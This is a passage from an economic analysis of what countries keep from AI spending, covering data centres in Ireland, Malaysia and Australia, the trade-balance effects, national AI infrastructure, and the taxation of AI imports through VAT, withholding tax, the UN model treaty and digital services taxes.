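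A large data centre needs only 1.8 full-time staff per megawatt of capacity and costs €1.3 million to €1.5 million per megawatt a year to run. Irish salaries in these jobs range from about €52,500 to €160,000, so wages make up 6 to 22 per cent of running costs.

KPMG's figures probably overstate what Ireland gains. Value added includes operating profit, which belongs to foreign shareholders where the operator is foreign-owned. KPMG also counts all the work that data centres pay for as a gain, although many of the electricians and engineers would otherwise have found other jobs. KPMG states that the study is not a cost-benefit analysis.

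Electricity is the largest cost missing from the total. Data centres used 7,663 gigawatt hours in 2025, 23 per cent of Ireland's electricity, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data centres accounted for 23% of all Ireland's electricity usage last year*. According to RTÉ, a report for the campaign group Friends of the Earth claims that this demand raises wholesale prices and costs each household about €90 a year. With about 1.8 million households, the total would be roughly €160 million a year, more than the taxes on employment from running the data centres. Most of this money goes to electricity producers, some of them Irish, so it is largely a transfer within the country.

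Ireland also gained an export industry. Irish construction companies that learned to build data centres at home earned about €2.1 billion from building them elsewhere in Europe in 2024. That revenue includes the cost of materials and foreign subcontractors, but it is larger than the value added from running all the data centres in Ireland.

Malaysia is at an earlier stage. AMRO expects its data centre capacity to grow from about 1 gigawatt at the end of 2025 to between 3 and 4 gigawatts by 2029. Most data centres create only 30 to 50 permanent jobs each. The government approved 33 data centre and cloud projects worth 34.6 billion ringgit in the first quarter of 2026, according to Bernama, the national news agency. If each project created 50 permanent jobs, the total would be 1,650, or one job for about every 21 million ringgit invested. Data centre investment has created 3,693 skilled jobs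 since 2021, according to a trade ministry reply to parliament that appears in MayCham's *MITI*.

The Star's *Data centres generate wider indirect economic spillover benefits* (2026) reports that the Malaysian government now sets conditions of up to 40 per cent local content for data centre projects. That will be hard to meet for AI data centres because the server rack is two-thirds of the cost. Even if Malaysian companies supplied everything else, local content would be only a third.

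Racks that foreign companies such as Wiwynn and Supermicro build in Malaysia might count towards the target. But their factories assemble imported chips, which account for most of a rack's price, so a project could meet a 40 per cent target while far less than 40 per cent of the money stayed in Malaysia. AMRO sees more promise in the approach of Ireland and Singapore, where local companies moved into software and business services around the data centres.

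### Australia's trade deficit

A country that replaces foreign-hosted AI with domestic data centres imports fewer services and more goods, and it owes more profit to foreign owners. The table covers a customer that spends 100 a year on AI for five years, with the same costs and rents as before, assuming the foreign owner bills through a local subsidiary.

| Over five years | Service bought from abroad | Foreign-owned data centre at home |
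|---|---|---|
| Services | −500 | 0 |
| Goods, mostly servers | 0 | −52 |
| Primary income | 0 | −418 |
| Current account | −500 | −470 |

The 30 that stays in the country is the 6 per cent from the earlier table. The servers all arrive in the first year, so the current account is 32 worse that year than if the customer had bought from abroad, and about 16 better in each later year.

Australia is in that first stage. In the March quarter of 2026 it ran a goods and services deficit of A$2.4 billion, its first since late 2017, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Balance of Payments and International Investment Position, Australia, March 2026* (2026). Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, attributes the deficit of nearly A$2 billion in the month of March to a surge in imported computer equipment. Imports from Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips,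 rose at the same time.

Computer equipment was not the only cause. Cyclones disrupted iron ore ports that quarter, so mining companies stockpiled ore instead of exporting it, as Westpac's *Lumps, bumps and technology waves* (2026) explains. The next quarter's deficit had little to do with data centres. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Fuel and vehicle imports widen Australia's trade deficit* (2026) attributes it to record imports of fuel and cars.

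Imports of computer equipment rose by a record 84.2 per cent in the September quarter, and the current account deficit reached A$37.7 billion, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Overseas travel and data centre imports widen trade deficit* (2026). More Australians also travelled abroad, and foreign-owned gas producers made larger profits.

The profits of foreign-owned data centres should appear later in Australia's accounts, under primary income. They will be hard to see there because Australia already had a primary income deficit of A$23.7 billion in the March quarter, mostly from other foreign investment.

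Economists disagree about how much data centre construction benefits Australia. Westpac estimates that data centres added about three-quarters of a percentage point to growth in the March quarter before imports, and that nearly 40 per cent of this was local value added. That local share is about 0.3 points, which equals Australia's total GDP growth for the quarter as reported in the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Statement on Monetary Policy* (2026). HSBC's chief economist for Australia, in Financial Newswire's *Data centres ‘barely boosting’ Australia’s growth*, calculates that imports cancel nearly 85 per cent of the contribution from IT investment, which would leave about 15 per cent.

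The two estimates are compatible because they cover different spending. Westpac's includes the construction of the buildings, most of which Australian companies do, while HSBC's is for IT investment, most of which goes on chips and hard drives. The American rack supports a domestic share of about a third for the whole project, since everything except the rack makes up 33 per cent of the cost. The share would be higher in a quarter with a lot of construction and few server deliveries.

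CommBank's *Australia’s data centre boom* (2026) forecasts about A$150 billion of building by 2030 but only 0.2 percentage points of extra GDP growth in each of 2026 and 2027. The gain may be smaller still, because Australia has few idle builders. Bloomberg Economics warns that spending on data centres could exceed 2 per cent of GDP in 2026–27 and force the central bank to keep interest rates higher, according to The Star's *Australia’s AI boom risks demand surge and higher rates* (2026). Higher rates would cut other spending, and part of the local value added would replace other work Australians would have done.

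### National AI infrastructure

Some governments want their own data centres, usually running open-weight models. They hope to keep the supplier's profit at home and to protect themselves if a foreign government cuts off access, as the United States did for nineteen days in June 2026.

Few countries have the machines to run AI services at home. According to research cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), only 39 countries host public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres from which cloud companies sell computing, and 30 of them offer the chips used for AI. The United States and China together have 49 cloud regions with such chips, and all other countries combined have 52. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, sees open-weight models as a way around this shortage, because smaller versions run on ordinary servers and local engineers can adapt them.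 He also argues that a country with cheap access to foreign models is still dependent, because it relies on a foreign platform instead of foreign hardware.

An openly licensed model can still be out of reach for countries without the data, computing power and skills to run it, as the head of the United Nations University points out in the foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026).

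Opponents argue that national infrastructure costs too much and does not end dependence. A country that builds its own data centre still buys the chips from the few companies that make them, under export rules set by those companies' governments. It also has to keep buying chips, because newer ones soon make the old ones uneconomic. A small country may not have enough work to use the data centre fully.

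Businesses in the invented middle-income country spend $144 million a year on tokens, which at list rents would pay for about 22 racks running day and night. But office workers use AI mostly during 40 of the 168 hours in a week. To serve them all at those times without foreign help, the country would need about 91 racks. These would cost $410 million to buy and install and $17 million a year to run, or about $500 million over five years.

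Whether this is a good investment depends mainly on what happens to prices:

| Over five years | Total cost | Foreign currency needed |
|---|---|---|
| National data centre | $500 million | $310 million |
| Foreign tokens, if prices stay the same | $720 million | $720 million |
| Foreign tokens, if prices halve every year | $280 million | $280 million |

If token prices stay the same, the national data centre saves money and more than halves the foreign currency the country needs. If token prices halve every year, the data centre costs nearly twice as much as buying tokens and uses slightly more foreign currency, because the country has paid in advance for machines that lose their value. Prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen much faster than that. Some of the fall comes from better models, which the country could also download and run on its own machines.

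The calculation favours the national project because it assumes that the open model does the work as well as the foreign one and that the country can hire the engineers. AMRO reports that Malaysia already has a shortage of skilled graduates, made worse by emigration, especially to Singapore. On the other hand, the country could run its machines at night on work that can wait, such as translating archives, or sell the spare hours to customers in other time zones.

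A government could protect hospitals, tax offices and the power grid against a cut-off by running a small open-weight model for them on fewer than 91 racks, and let everyone else buy the cheapest service available. This would save little foreign currency, but it would provide the protection at a fraction of the price of a full national data centre. The full data centre makes more sense as an export business, for a country that has cheap electricity and can sell computing to its neighbours.

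### Building on bought models and owning the suppliers

A country keeps more of the spending when its firms build products on foreign models than when it hosts those models in a foreign-owned data centre. The application firm in the earlier table kept 60 of every 100 in the country, ten times as much as the foreign-owned data centre, without importing any chips. It earns this from things the model's developer does not have, such as knowledge of Chilean tender rules or a contract with a local hospital. The Japanese ministry team that studied the digital deficit also recommended this approach.

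The firm's share shrinks if the developer raises its prices or starts to sell the same product itself. If the firm's token bill rose from 30 to 45 and its customers refused to pay more, it would lose its whole profit. A firm that can switch between several models, including open-weight ones, is in a stronger position. If a foreign company bought the firm, the 15 of profit would go abroad and the country would keep 45.

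A country can also recover some of the profits by owning shares in the suppliers. Norway invests much of its oil income abroad through a sovereign wealth fund, which owns on average about 1.5 per cent of the shares in the world's listed companies. Its holdings include Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent. When Norwegian firms spend more on AI from these companies and the companies' profits rise, the fund gains too.

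The invented country's whole AI import bill is $204 million a year. To earn that much from shares that cost 30 times their yearly profits, its fund would have to buy $6.1 billion worth. That is 1.2 per cent of the country's GDP and, if its foreign exchange reserves cover three months of imports, a fifth of those reserves. A country whose reserves cover only half a month of imports does not have that money to invest. The shares are also an imperfect hedge, because their prices depend on investors' expectations worldwide and on the companies' businesses other than AI, and they can fall while the country's AI import bill rises.

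Most of the gain would not appear in the current account. The balance of payments rules count only dividends as a small shareholder's income from a company, and technology companies keep most of their profits. The rise in the value of the shares appears in the international investment position, the record of what a country owns and owes abroad.

In the September quarter of 2026, Australia's net foreign liabilities fell by A$22.7 billion, to A$640.0 billion, despite a current account deficit of A$37.7 billion, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics. Australian pension funds and other institutions had bought more foreign shares, and the shares they already held had gained value. The deficit and the fall in liabilities together imply gains of about A$60 billion from changes in share prices, exchange rates and other valuations. The statistics do not show how much of this came from technology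 companies, and a fall in share prices would reverse it.

### How large the users' gains are

Users probably gain more than a country can capture from the suppliers. KPMG estimates that data centres in Ireland "underpin" €104 billion a year of value added in six sectors, including finance, health care and retail. That is 19.4 per cent of Ireland's total and 47 times the €2.23 billion from building and running the data centres.

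The €104 billion measures how much output depends on the data centres, and the gain from having them is much smaller. KPMG asked businesses what share of their work needs a data centre within 50 kilometres and how important a fast connection is. It turned the answers into percentages, so an importance score of 9 out of 10 became 90 per cent, and applied them to each sector's output. If the data centres closed, banks and shops would move their systems elsewhere at some cost, so the economy would not shrink by a fifth.

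*Data Centres in Economic Statistics* (2026), from the Australian Bureau of Statistics, notes that data centres employ too few people to raise national productivity much by themselves, so the wider gains depend on how far other industries adopt cloud computing and AI. On the cautious estimate used earlier, the invented country gains about $1.75 billion a year from higher productivity after ten years, far more than it would keep if its whole AI import bill were spent at home.

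Policies to keep more of the spending in the country can cost more than they bring in. If the country required its firms to use local data centres and kept 37 per cent of the spending, it would gain about $75 million a year. It would lose the same amount if weaker or more expensive models reduced users' gains by just over 4 per cent.

The trade-off changes as the AI bill grows. If the country spent ten times as much on AI and its users gained no more than before, the same policy would capture $750 million, and users' gains would have to fall by more than 40 per cent to offset that amount. A government could reasonably let its firms buy the best model now and reconsider when the bill is a much larger share of GDP.

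## What AI imports do to tax revenue

When a local firm builds its product on a foreign AI model, about 60 of every 100 in revenue can stay in the country as wages and profit, and the government can tax both. If the customer pays a foreign developer directly, the government can only try to tax the developer's profit, the purchase or the payment. The examples below assume a firm that pays 100 for foreign AI and deducts it as a cost, in a country that taxes profits at 25 per cent and both consumption and wages at 20 per cent.

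### Profit tax

A foreign AI company usually owes no profit tax in its customers' country. Under tax treaties, the country can tax the company's profit only if the company has a permanent establishment there, such as an office or a branch. Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026) trace this rule to 1928 in *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, an IMF working paper. A developer that sells through its website and answers requests from computers abroad has no such establishment, so the government collects no profit tax from it on the 100, however profitable the sale.

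A local subsidiary does owe profit tax, but only on what remains after it has paid its parent. If it collects the 100, pays 90 for the use of the model and spends 7 on staff, its profit is 3 and its tax, at 25 per cent, is 0.75. If the parent charged 80, the tax would be 3.25. Tax authorities can challenge the price by comparing it with what unrelated companies would agree, but few comparable deals exist for a frontier model. Trade between related companies is common, making up 54 per cent of American exports of digitally deliverable services in 2023. Australia does not let very large groups deduct certain payments to related companies in places that tax profits at less than 15 per cent, but rules of this kind can also disallow deductions for genuine costs.

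Some countries have tried to replace the office test with a "significant economic presence" rule, which makes a foreign company taxable once it has enough revenue or users in the country. India, Indonesia, Colombia, Kenya, Nigeria and Slovakia have adopted such a rule or a similar one. Where a treaty applies, it usually overrides the rule. Without a treaty, the government still has to decide how much of the company's profit it can tax, and the standard method allocates profit according to the staff, assets and risks located in the country. A developer with none of these there would have a taxable presence but a taxable profit of about zero.

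Kenya and Nigeria avoid this problem by taxing payments instead of profits. Kenya's tax works much like a tax on turnover, and Nigeria collects its tax by withholding. A country could also tax a presumed profit. If it assumed that the developer earns 10 on every 100 of sales, a 25% tax would raise 2.5. It would then have to collect that tax from a company with no staff or property in the country. Pillar One, an international plan from 2021, would have given market countries a share of the largest multinationals' profits, but it has stalled and would have covered fewer than 100 groups.

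### Value added tax

Value added tax (VAT) avoids these difficulties because it taxes consumption and tax treaties do not restrict it. Each business charges VAT on its sales and reclaims the VAT on its purchases, so the cost falls on the final consumer. To tax imported services, the law has to treat the sale as taking place where the customer is. Hebous and colleagues point out that some countries still treat it as taking place where the supplier does the work, so they collect no VAT on a foreign chatbot.

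How a government collects VAT on imported AI services depends on the buyer. For sales to households, it requires the foreign supplier to register and pay the tax, as more than 60 countries do for digital services and cheap imported goods. At a 20% rate, a $20 subscription then costs $24, and $4 goes to the treasury. For sales to businesses, most countries use a "reverse charge", under which the buyer declares the VAT itself. A firm that buys $100 of AI services declares $20 of VAT and reclaims it in the same return, so the government receives nothing from the purchase.

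VAT is the one major tax whose revenue does not change when a firm replaces employees with imported software, as long as the firm's sales stay the same. At a 20% rate, a firm that sells its work for 1,000 charges its customers 200 of VAT, whether it produced that work with staff, foreign AI or local AI.

Banks, hospitals, schools and public bodies often cannot reclaim VAT because their own services are exempt, so the government keeps the tax they pay on AI services. If the country has no reverse charge, which makes the buyer account for VAT on imported services, a bank facing a 20% VAT rate pays 100 to a foreign AI supplier but 120 to a local one with the same pre-tax price. This gives the bank a strong reason to buy abroad. For a country that hopes to develop its own AI industry, removing this price difference may matter more than the revenue.

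The invented middle-income country spends $60 million a year on subscriptions and $144 million on tokens for businesses. VAT on the subscriptions brings in $12 million. If exempt buyers account for a quarter of the business spending, VAT on their purchases adds $7.2 million. The $19.2 million total would be about 0.02 per cent of the country's tax revenue if it collects a fifth of its GDP in taxes. Hebous and colleagues estimate that a fully effective VAT on digital services could raise up to 3.4 per cent of tax revenue in emerging economies. That figure covers all services that could be delivered digitally, including domestic ones, so AI would account for very little of it today.

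### Withholding tax and the Indian cloud cases

A withholding tax applies to the payment itself. The firm deducts, say, 10 from the 100, pays it to its own government and sends the supplier 90. National law can define the taxable payments freely, but a treaty often removes the right to tax them. Most treaties let the paying country tax royalties, usually at a reduced rate, and some also let it tax fees for technical services. Any other payment counts as business profit, which the paying country can tax only if the supplier has a permanent establishment there. An AI supplier therefore wants its fee to be classed as neither a royalty nor a fee for technical services.

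An Indian court considered this question in a dispute over Amazon's cloud business. Snapdeal, an Indian online retailer, had paid Amazon Web Services for hosting without withholding tax. The tax officer assessed Amazon Web Services on 2.5 billion rupees of Indian income for one year and 10.1 billion for another. At 15 per cent, the highest rate that the treaty between India and the United States allowed for those years, the total tax would be about 1.9 billion rupees. Nobody alleged that the company had a permanent establishment in India, so the case depended on how to classify the fees.

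In the Delhi High Court's *Commissioner of Income Tax* (2025), the judges rejected each of the officer's arguments:

| Tax officer's argument | Court's answer |
|---|---|
| Customers use Amazon's software and trademarks, so they pay royalties | They get access to a service and no right to exploit the intellectual property commercially |
| Customers use Amazon's servers, so they pay royalties for equipment | Amazon uses the servers to provide its service and places no hardware at a customer's exclusive disposal |
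| Amazon's engineers give technical support, so the fees are for technical services | Help with using the service does not "make available" skills or know-how to the customer, as the treaty requires |

The same court had already ruled the same way on subscriptions to software from the American company Salesforce and on cloud services from a Microsoft company.

A firm that buys tokens is in much the same position as Snapdeal, because it sends text to somebody else's machine, receives an answer and acquires no rights in the model. Under this reasoning, India would collect nothing on the 100. Other AI contracts come closer to the taxable categories. A reseller with a licence to copy and distribute the model is probably paying a royalty. A bank that rents a dedicated server may be paying for the use of equipment, and a developer that teaches the bank's engineers to build their own system may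 be making know-how available.

Courts and governments elsewhere can reach a different result. Some tax authorities argue that using software also means using its copyright, which would make the fee a royalty. Malaysia has widened its definition of royalties to include images and sounds transmitted electronically. Uruguay and Paraguay tax some digital services that households buy, and require financial intermediaries such as card companies to withhold the tax.

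Revenue also depends on who bears the tax. Many contracts contain a "gross-up" clause, which requires the customer to cover any withholding tax. To leave the supplier with 100 after a 10 per cent tax, the customer must pay 111.1, of which the government takes 11.1. The customer deducts the extra cost from its taxable profit, so its profit tax falls by 2.8 and the government gains only 8.3. The current account does not improve, because imports rise to 111.1 and the tax counts as a transfer of 11.1 from abroad, which leaves the balance at −100. If the supplier absorbed the tax, the balance would be −90. Suppliers are probably in a good position to pass the tax on, because so few companies sell frontier models.

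Withholding tax also applies to the full payment, regardless of the supplier's costs. A supplier that earns a profit of 8 on the 100 pays 10 in tax and loses 2 on the sale. It can often credit the 10 against tax in its home country, but the credit is of little immediate use to a developer that makes no profit overall.

### The UN model treaty

The United Nations publishes a model tax treaty that countries can use in negotiations. It gives the customer's country more taxing rights than the OECD model does, and its recent versions let that country tax many services even if the provider has no permanent establishment there. Its articles are binding only between countries that have included them in a treaty.

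| Article | What it lets the paying country tax | Payments for AI it would probably cover |
|---|---|---|
| 12A, added in 2017 | Fees that businesses pay for managerial, technical and consultancy services | Consultants abroad who design an AI system |
| 12B, added in 2021 | Automated digital services for businesses and households, including cloud computing | Tokens and chatbot subscriptions |
| 12AA, new in the 2025 model | Fees for any service, apart from those under Article 12B | Consultants, data labelling and other human work |
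| 12 on royalties, wider in the 2025 model | Payments for software, even if the buyer does not use the copyright | A paid licence to run a model on the buyer's own servers |

Article 12B matters most for inference, because inference requires almost no human involvement. The UN's commentary recommends a rate of 3 to 4 per cent of the payment, though a supplier can choose to pay tax on its net income instead. At 3 per cent, the government would collect 3 of the firm's 100.

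The UN Tax Committee released the 2025 UN Model Tax Convention on 28 August 2026 (IBFD, *UN Tax Committee Releases 2025 UN Model Tax Convention*, 2026). Its Article 12AA replaces Article 12A and an older article on independent professionals (Wildan, *UN Officially Releases UN Model 2025*, 2026). A committee working paper (United Nations, 2025) proposed keeping the old texts in an annex because many treaties would reflect them for some time. According to Hebous and colleagues, no treaty in force as of July 2026 contained Article 12B or 12AA, so for now neither raises any money.

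The categories also overlap. Tax Justice Network's *How the UN model tax treaty shapes the UN tax convention* (2025) describes the new royalty definition as covering software payments unrelated to copyright. Subscription payments for an office package with a built-in assistant could then count as royalties, fees for an automated service, or both. Oguttu (2026) argues in *Some Policy Reflections on the Envisaged New Article 12AA (Fees for Services)* that Article 12AA may deepen uncertainty unless the UN coordinates it with its wider reforms, which include a protocol on taxing cross-border services. The draft protocol is due to go to the General Assembly in 2027. A minority of the UN committee opposed Article 12AA on principle, because it moves taxation from where people provide a service to where the payer is resident.

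### A forecast for Article 12AA

In *Economic impact of Article 12AA* (2026), the consultancy Oxford Economics predicts that widespread adoption of the article would cut developing economies' exports of technical and professional services by about 4.2 per cent and their imports by about 4.1 per cent. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a worldwide business association, paid for the study. ICC members would have to pay the tax, and the ICC had raised concerns about a draft of the article before the study appeared. In June 2025 it criticised the article's breadth, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Business Groups Remain Critical of UN Model Treaty Change* (2025). Oxford Economics says it had full editorial control.

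The forecast compares today's tax rules with a scenario in which all developing countries except tax havens charge at least 15 per cent tax on payments for foreign services. Where they have treaties, the scenario caps the rate at 3 per cent for suppliers in rich countries and 10 per cent for suppliers in other developing countries. Oxford Economics estimates the resulting fall in trade using an IMF study by Liu, Klemm and Lal, which found that each extra percentage point of withholding tax reduces trade in these services between two countries by about 1 per cent. It then uses a trade model of about 143 countries to estimate the effects worldwide, and a second model of 88 countries to estimate the effect on investment and GDP.

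A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer for imports. Rich countries supply about four-fifths of these imports. If the tax rose by 3 points on imports from rich countries and by 10 points on the rest, and each point cut imports by 1 per cent, imports would fall by 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4 per cent. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether the 1 per cent figure applies to a country's total imports or only to its trade with one partner.

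The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group that defends the article, disputes this point in particular. Its *Disservicing the South* (2026) quotes the IMF study's own finding of little evidence that higher withholding taxes reduce a country's total payments for services. Buyers seem to switch to suppliers in countries with lower rates. This weakens the forecast of lower imports, but it also means the tax would raise less than its rate suggests, unless many countries adopted the same rate together.

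The two sides also disagree about who would lose. China and India account for 57 per cent of the exports in the Oxford Economics study, and the Tax Justice Network finds that four in five of the study's developing countries import more of these services than they export. The sample leaves out 42 of Africa's 54 countries, although African governments had pushed for the negotiations. The Tax Justice Network also says that Oxford Economics counts the harm from higher taxes but not the benefit of spending the money.

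The budget forecast is the weakest part of the Oxford Economics study. Higher withholding taxes would raise $7.0 billion a year, but a predicted 0.08 per cent fall in GDP would cost $7.0 billion and other effects would cost $241 million. The net loss would be $241 million, and it would disappear if GDP fell by 0.077 per cent instead. Oxford Economics reports that the net loss remained under its alternative assumptions, some of which made it larger. Hebous and colleagues call the effects uncertain. Even so, many delegates from OECD countries praised the study during the UN negotiations, according to Tax Justice Network's *Serious flaws in the ICC’s report on cross-border services* (2026).

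The forecast provides little information about taxing AI itself, because its data cover business and financial services, while statisticians record AI under computer services. Oxford Economics also notes that automated services fall under Article 12B. The forecast is more relevant to countries such as India and the Philippines, whose service exporters could face new taxes in other developing countries while their clients in rich countries adopt AI.

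### When the AI replaces wages or raises profit

The table shows what the government collects on the purchase of 100, before any change in the rest of the firm's accounts.

| Tax | Revenue |
|---|---|
| Profit tax on a supplier without a permanent establishment | 0 |
| VAT, if the buyer reclaims it | 0 |
| VAT, if the buyer is a household or an exempt body | 20 |
| Withholding tax, if the payment counts as business profit | 0 |
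| Withholding tax of 3 per cent under Article 12B | 3 |
| Withholding tax of 10 per cent, if the supplier bears it | 10 |
| Withholding tax of 10 per cent, if the customer bears it | 8.3 |

The firm also deducts the 100 from its taxable profit, which reduces its profit tax by 25. Whether the government loses that 25 depends on what else changes:

change in revenue = profit tax rate × (wages saved + extra sales − AI cost) − wage tax rate × wages saved + withholding tax

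| What the 100 of AI does | Firm's profit tax | Taxes on wages | Total | Total with a withholding tax of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | −25 | 0 | −25 | −15 |
| Replaces 100 of local wages | 0 | −20 | −20 | −10 |
| Replaces 150 of local wages | +12.5 | −30 | −17.5 | −7.5 |
| Adds 300 of export sales at no other cost | +50 | 0 | +50 | +60 |

When the AI costs the same as the wages it replaces, the firm's profit does not change, because it swaps one deductible cost for another. The government loses the tax that the employees paid, unless they find other jobs at the same pay. If they stay out of work, it also loses the VAT on what they used to buy, which was about 13 if they spent all of their take-home pay of 80 on taxed goods.

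Very cheap AI can reverse the result. At these tax rates, the government breaks even when AI costs a fifth of the wages it replaces, because the tax on the extra profit then equals the lost tax on wages. If AI costs only a tenth of those wages, the invented country's firms would spend $144 million on tokens and save $1,440 million in wages. Profit tax would rise by $324 million and wage taxes would fall by $288 million, a net gain of $36 million even if none of the workers found another job.

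This gain requires firms to keep the savings and pay the full tax rate on them. If they shifted half of the extra profit abroad, the government would lose $126 million. If competition forced them to cut prices instead, the revenue would depend on what their customers did with the money. In a country that taxes wages more heavily than profits, the government loses revenue however much firms save on wages. Some people propose recovering the lost revenue by taxing AI, but Hebous and Klemm (2026) argue in *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?* that such taxes are ill-suited because people ultimately bear the burden.

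The export case matters most for policy. A withholding tax raises at most 10 on a payment that indirectly changes revenue by between −25 and +50. If the tax led the firm not to buy the AI that won it 300 of exports, the government would lose 50 in trying to collect 10. But if the AI does nothing useful, the tax recovers part of the cost of the deduction.

### Tax breaks for foreign data centres

Some governments give up tax on foreign companies' AI income to attract their data centres. India made one of the longest such commitments in 2026. A foreign company that sells cloud services worldwide from Indian data centres pays no Indian tax on its foreign income until 2047, according to the government's explainer, *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (Press Information Bureau, 2026). RegFollower (2026) reports that the exemption took effect with the Finance Act of 30 March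 2026.

India still taxes the local companies involved. An Indian company must operate the data centre, and the foreign company must sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller. The original conditions, as described in International Tax Review's *Rewiring digital nexus*, also barred the foreign company from owning or operating the physical infrastructure. If the data centre company belongs to the same group as the foreign company, the tax authorities accept a profit of 15 per cent of its costs without detailed checks.

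The original law also required the government to approve each foreign company and data centre by name. KPMG's *A silent resolve in tax policy* (2026) describes fears that this would bring back India's old system of business permits. A bill described in TaxGuru's *Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026 Proposes Key Changes* (2026) proposed removing that requirement and letting Indian operators lease their data centres instead of owning them. The bill became law on 17 August, with effect from 1 April, according to Rao's *India's Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Act 2026* (2026).

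The American server rack from the earlier examples costs about $1.1 million a year to own and run. A 15 per cent profit on that cost would give the Indian operator about $164,000, on which India would collect about $41,000 at a tax rate of 25 per cent. At the lowest list rent, the foreign company would earn $6.6 million from the rack, pay the operator about $1.25 million and keep $5.35 million before its own costs elsewhere. A 25 per cent tax on that amount would come to about $1.3 million, more than 30 times what India would collect from the operator.

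India may not have lost that $1.3 million. If rents fell close to costs, the foreign company would have little profit to tax. Without the tax break, it might also have built the data centre elsewhere or disputed India's right to tax the income. Other governments compete for the same projects. The Press Information Bureau reports that data centres made up more than a fifth of the value of new foreign investment projects worldwide in 2025. An American executive order offers large data centres loans, grants and tax incentives. Countries that match each other's tax breaks give up revenue without changing where companies build.

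The reseller requirement lets India collect some tax on sales to Indian customers. In the earlier example, the reseller kept 10 of every 100 for wages and 6 as profit, on which India would collect about 3.5 in tax at the assumed rates. An American developer that serves Indian firms directly from computers in the United States does not need the tax break. India collects no income tax from it on those sales as long as the courts treat its fees as they treated Amazon's.

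## Digital services taxes and the disputes over them

Tax treaties stop most countries from taxing the profit of an AI developer that has no office there. A digital services tax (DST) avoids this restriction by taxing a percentage of the revenue that a large digital company earns from users in the country. Governments that levy one maintain that treaties on income do not cover a charge on revenue. France introduced a 3 per cent DST in 2019, drawing on an EU proposal that member states had failed to agree on, according to PwC's *State of play of DSTs and other similar measures*.

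### How the tax works

A DST applies only to large groups and only to the services on a list. Under Part 2 of the UK's *Finance Act 2020*, a group must pay if its listed services earn more than £500 million a year worldwide and more than £25 million from UK users. The formula is

tax = 2% × (UK revenue from listed services − £25 million).

An AI search company with £1 billion of worldwide search revenue, £125 million of it from UK users, would owe the UK £2 million, because the 2 per cent tax exempts the first £25 million of UK revenue. France taxes all French revenue at 3 per cent once a group passes the thresholds, so the same company would owe €3.75 million on €125 million of French revenue.

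Like a withholding tax, a DST ignores the supplier's costs, so a rate of 3 per cent takes all the profit of a company that keeps only 3 of every 100 in revenue. The UK therefore offers groups another formula:

tax = 0.8 × operating margin × (UK revenue from listed services − £25 million).

This is cheaper for any group with a margin below 2.5 per cent. At a margin of 1 per cent the search company would owe £0.8 million, and if its UK search business lost money it would owe nothing. AI companies with high computing costs might well choose this option. How much of a model's training cost they could deduct is debatable, because the Act allows shared expenses only as far as is "just and reasonable".

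### Whether the existing taxes reach AI

Parliaments wrote these laws for social networks, search engines and online marketplaces, before there were paid chatbots. The last three rows of the table show how the laws apply to AI.

| | UK | France | Italy | Austria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 2 per cent | 3 per cent | 3 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Worldwide threshold | £500 million from taxed services | €750 million from taxed services | €750 million of revenue of any kind | €750 million of revenue of any kind |
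| Local threshold | £25 million | €25 million | None since 2025 | €25 million |
| Taxed services | Social media, search engines, online marketplaces | Platforms that connect users, targeted advertising | Platforms that connect users, targeted advertising, sale of user data | Online advertising |
| Paid chatbot | Probably outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| AI search with advertising | Inside | Inside if the advertising is targeted | Inside if the advertising is targeted | Inside |
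| Use sold by the token | Outside, with one possible exception | Outside | Outside | Outside |

The UK result depends on what counts as a search engine, which the Act does not define. *Search Engines*, guidance from the British tax authority HMRC, describes one as a service whose core purpose is to let users search for webpages or information across the internet. General chatbots search the web, but people also use them to write, translate and program. An assistant that people used mainly for searching would be taxable even if they paid by subscription, because the Act covers all revenue connected with a search engine, not only advertising revenue.

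The possible exception for tokens comes from another page of HMRC's *Digital Services Tax Manual*. When a website shows search results produced by an outside company, HMRC normally treats that company as the search engine. HMRC could treat an AI developer the same way if a British website paid it by the token to search the web and answer visitors' questions. Ordinary token sales, such as those to a firm that drafts tenders, are closer to cloud services, which the British tax leaves out, as the campaign group TaxWatch (2025) notes.

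French law taxes interfaces through which users contact and interact with other users, according to French Business Law's *Article 299 of the French General Tax Code*. A chatbot subscription falls outside this provision because the user interacts with a model. A developer that added a feed where users shared pictures made with the model would come closer to being taxed. The law excludes platforms where contact between users is incidental to supplying digital content. In 2022 the tax authority had to change its guidance on the limits of this exclusion after judges annulled part of it, according to CMS's *Actualité de la taxe française sur les services numériques*.

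France's digital services tax covers advertising only if the seller targets it with data about the user. A question typed into AI search is probably such data, so the tax would cover a hotel advertisement shown beside a question about Lisbon, but not a banner shown to every visitor.

The worldwide thresholds matter most for a company that has only begun to sell advertising. Britain and France count only revenue from taxed services towards theirs, so a developer with billions in subscription revenue and €100 million in advertising revenue would owe nothing. Italy counts all revenue, and abolished its local threshold of €5.5 million in December 2024, so the same developer would owe 3 per cent on all its revenue from targeted advertising there.

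A country that copied any of these four laws would therefore collect almost nothing on its current AI imports, which consist of subscriptions and tokens.

### What the taxes raise

The UK, France, Italy, Spain and Austria collected about $3.6 billion in digital services taxes in 2025 and have collected $13.1 billion since 2020, according to *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026) by CCIA, a lobby group for American technology companies. The country figures in CCIA's press release add up to slightly less, about $3.5 billion.

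| Country | Receipts in 2025 |
|---|---|
| UK | $1,250 million |
| France | $875 million |
| Italy | $720 million |
| Spain | $463 million |
| Austria | $155 million |

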